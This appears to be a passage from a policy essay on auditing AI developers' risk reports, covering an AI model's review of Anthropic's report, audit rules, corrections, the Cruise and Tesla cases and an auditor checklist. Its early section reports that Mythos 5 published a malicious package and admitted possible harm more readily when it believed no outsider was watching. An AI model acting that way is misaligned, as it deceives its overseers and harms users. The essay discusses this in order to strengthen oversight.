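Claude began by declaring that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It found the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful to the record but, according to The Next Web, made three objections. The first was that part of the text was more reassuring than the full record supported. The second was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The third was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative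 about the model's alignment, although Anthropic could have published a more abstract description.

Claude also disclosed that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the official risk level. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time, and published the report with the review attached.

This method is promising because the model compared the draft with internal records, which is close to tracing. An outside reader couldn't have made any of these objections. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read all 186 pages, took a moderately positive view of the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi), but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Claude's review gives limited grounds for that presumption, because nobody can search a large company's records thoroughly in 24 minutes, and the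 records may not have included those of contractors and outside evaluators.

The conflict of interest was greater than Claude declared. Mythos 5 had published the malicious package on PyPI, and Anthropic gave incidents of that kind as its reason for raising the level of risk. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 stood out among its models for biased reasoning. When questioned about its own incident, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if it believed that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic published the review of the risk report, so the model might have withheld something from it if it behaved the same way.

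None of this shows that the review was dishonest, and its objections were real. But it would be safer to use several models, including one from another company, and to plant a few known omissions in the draft to see how many each model finds. People should then trace a sample of events themselves. An AI reviewer is cheap enough for a developer to run on every quarterly report, as long as nobody counts it as the independent audit.

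### Audit laws and the White House accord

Until now, outside audits have happened mostly because developers agreed to them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can demand an external review of the company's risk reports but had not done so by August.

Illinois requires large AI developers to have independent audits, and California's approach includes a registry of auditors, which helps to keep out those who lack the skills or have a stake in the result. Neither measure by itself requires anyone to check that a company's reports are complete. An auditor whose task is to decide whether a company followed its published safety procedures can read the procedures, interview the staff who apply them and reach a favourable opinion without opening any transcripts.

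In September 2026 several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge is voluntary and, as described, lets each developer and its partner choose the tests. A developer could honour it with a review like the one in October, which did not go beyond the company's own report.

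The simplest remedy is for the auditor's contract to require tracing from named sources, a minimum number of events, and access to the contractors' records, whichever law or pledge led to the audit. A regulator could make those terms standard. Auditors would probably object to giving any opinion on completeness, because nobody knows the true number of events. They could instead report what they traced and how much of it reached the filed report, which would be more informative.

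### When a filed report turns out to be wrong

A developer will find some omissions only after filing. The American state laws don't require it to amend its report, so it needs its own rule. It should amend whenever a new fact changes whether an event qualifies, who was affected, what the model did, or when the developer first knew. For a newly discovered event, it should file a separate notice, which has its own deadline, and correct any total that left the event out. Spelling mistakes and broken links can wait for the next version.

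Compute totals need particular care because adding a forgotten job can show that a model was already over the American threshold. The company then has to recheck every event involving that model that it excluded because the model seemed too small.

Each revision should state the date of the change, the date the company learned the new fact, the old text, the new text and the reason. Readers need the reason because similar corrections can have very different causes. Anthropic (2026) lists dated changes at the front of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a document that describes the models' tests and risks. On 25 June it changed the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low", and explained that the summary had not matched the section it summarised. Without that explanation, the change would look as if the company had quietly improved its own rating.

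In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". The company explains that the February report didn't consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Disclosing this coverage error helps other developers check whether they left out the same platforms.

The old version of a corrected report should stay available. METR revised its review of the February report, kept both versions online and added an appendix that lists the differences. If a company replaces the file, readers of the old and new versions will disagree without knowing why. The company should send the correction to everyone who received the original, including the regulator, the board and the auditor. It should also tell the organisation affected by the event, and any firm that relied on a compute total to work out its own legal duties.

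### Cruise and Tesla

Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required car makers to report certain crashes involving automated driving and to correct those reports. The order sets short deadlines for reporting serious crashes, counted from when the company receives notice of the crash. NHTSA gives each report a version number in its public data, so readers can see whether a company has revised it.

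On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about six metres. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

Those reports included the crash, which another driver had caused, but left out the dragging, which the taxi itself did and which a safety regulator most needed to know about. An AI developer could make the same omission by reporting that a contractor's mistake let a model reach an outside server, but leaving out what the model did there. The entry has to cover every separate action that could qualify.

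Cruise's problem also differed from First American's because many employees knew what had happened. A law firm that Cruise hired found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff had planned to show officials a video instead of describing the dragging, but a poor connection interrupted the video. Cruise needed somebody with the authority to stop a report that its own staff knew was misleading, which a better channel for passing facts upwards would not have provided.

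California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA decided to examine the cause and check whether there were older crashes that Tesla still hadn't reported. Checking for missing reports is the right response to any late report, because a fault that delays some reports may have stopped others altogether, and fixing it only helps with future crashes.

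### Penalties and prompt correction

A company that discovers its own omission has to decide whether to reveal it. Let $F$ be the fine for an omission that the regulator discovers, $q$ the chance of discovery, $R$ the cost of reporting the event (in bad publicity or a delayed launch), and $f$ a smaller fine for companies that correct themselves. Correction is the cheaper choice if

$$R + f < qF$$

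With a fine of $3 million and a 20 per cent chance of discovery, a company that stays silent pays $600,000 on average. If reporting costs $400,000, the fine for self-correction has to be below $200,000 for correction to be cheaper than silence. But the fine shouldn't be zero, because then a company could wait to see whether anybody noticed and pay no more for reporting late than for reporting on time.

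If reporting costs $2 million, even a complete amnesty won't persuade the company to report, so the regulator has to raise the fine or the chance of discovery, $q$. At an 80 per cent chance, silence would cost $2.4 million on average. Tracing audits raise $q$ and frighten staff less than a much larger fine would. Real companies don't decide by arithmetic alone. Some report because it is right, and Cruise lost far more from its suspended permits than from its fines.

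Lenient treatment of self-correction has a serious weakness, which is that a company may "discover" an omission only when a journalist calls. It should therefore have conditions. The company has to come forward before it has reason to expect exposure, within a fixed period such as ten days of finding the omission, and with an explanation of why it missed the event and whether other units made the same mistake. Anthropic's disclosure of its fourth incident would probably meet the first of these conditions, and Google's confirmation after a press report would not. (Neither company necessarily had a legal duty to report.)

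An omission that a signatory knew about deserves the full penalty even if the company later corrects it. Protecting companies that report honest mistakes seems better than penalising them, since the regulator depends on companies' own searches for most of what it learns. Individual employees need stronger protection than the company does. A researcher who finds that last quarter's return was wrong should be confident that they won't lose their job for admitting it.

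### A checklist for the auditor

A report is complete enough if every known omission has been corrected and any that could plausibly remain wouldn't change what a regulator, a director or a victim would do. An auditor can't certify that nothing is missing, but could use ten checks to judge whether a report meets this standard. The numbers in the checks are starting points, and a regulator might reasonably set stricter ones.

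1. The auditor rebuilds the list of units from payroll, contracts, cloud accounts and model-access logs. Every unit has filed a return, or the report names it as missing.
2. The scheduler's list of runs matches the archive. The report lists any run whose records nobody could search.
3. The auditor traces at least 60 qualifying events from three or more sources that the reporting team didn't prepare. If all 60 reach the report, the loss rate for such events is probably below 5 per cent. One missing severe event is enough to fail this check.
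4. Somebody outside the search team has planted test cases, including some with misleading reasoning by the model, and the report gives the share that the search found.
5. Every excluded event has a written reason, a criterion, a name and a second reader. The auditor agrees with the decision in nearly all of a random sample.
6. Each contractor and outside evaluator has supplied a full list of its runs, and both sides have explained the differences.
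7. For each event, the register shows who first saw evidence of it and when. Events near the end of a period appear in one report or the other.
8. The compute ledger accounts for the available chip-hours to within its usual error, and the auditor can trace each model's total back through its saved weights and synthetic data.
9. The executive who signed can explain the doubtful cases. Staff two levels below the unit heads, interviewed in private, know of no serious event that is missing.
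10. The company has corrected the omissions found in earlier reports, told everyone who relied on them, and searched its other units for the same mistake.
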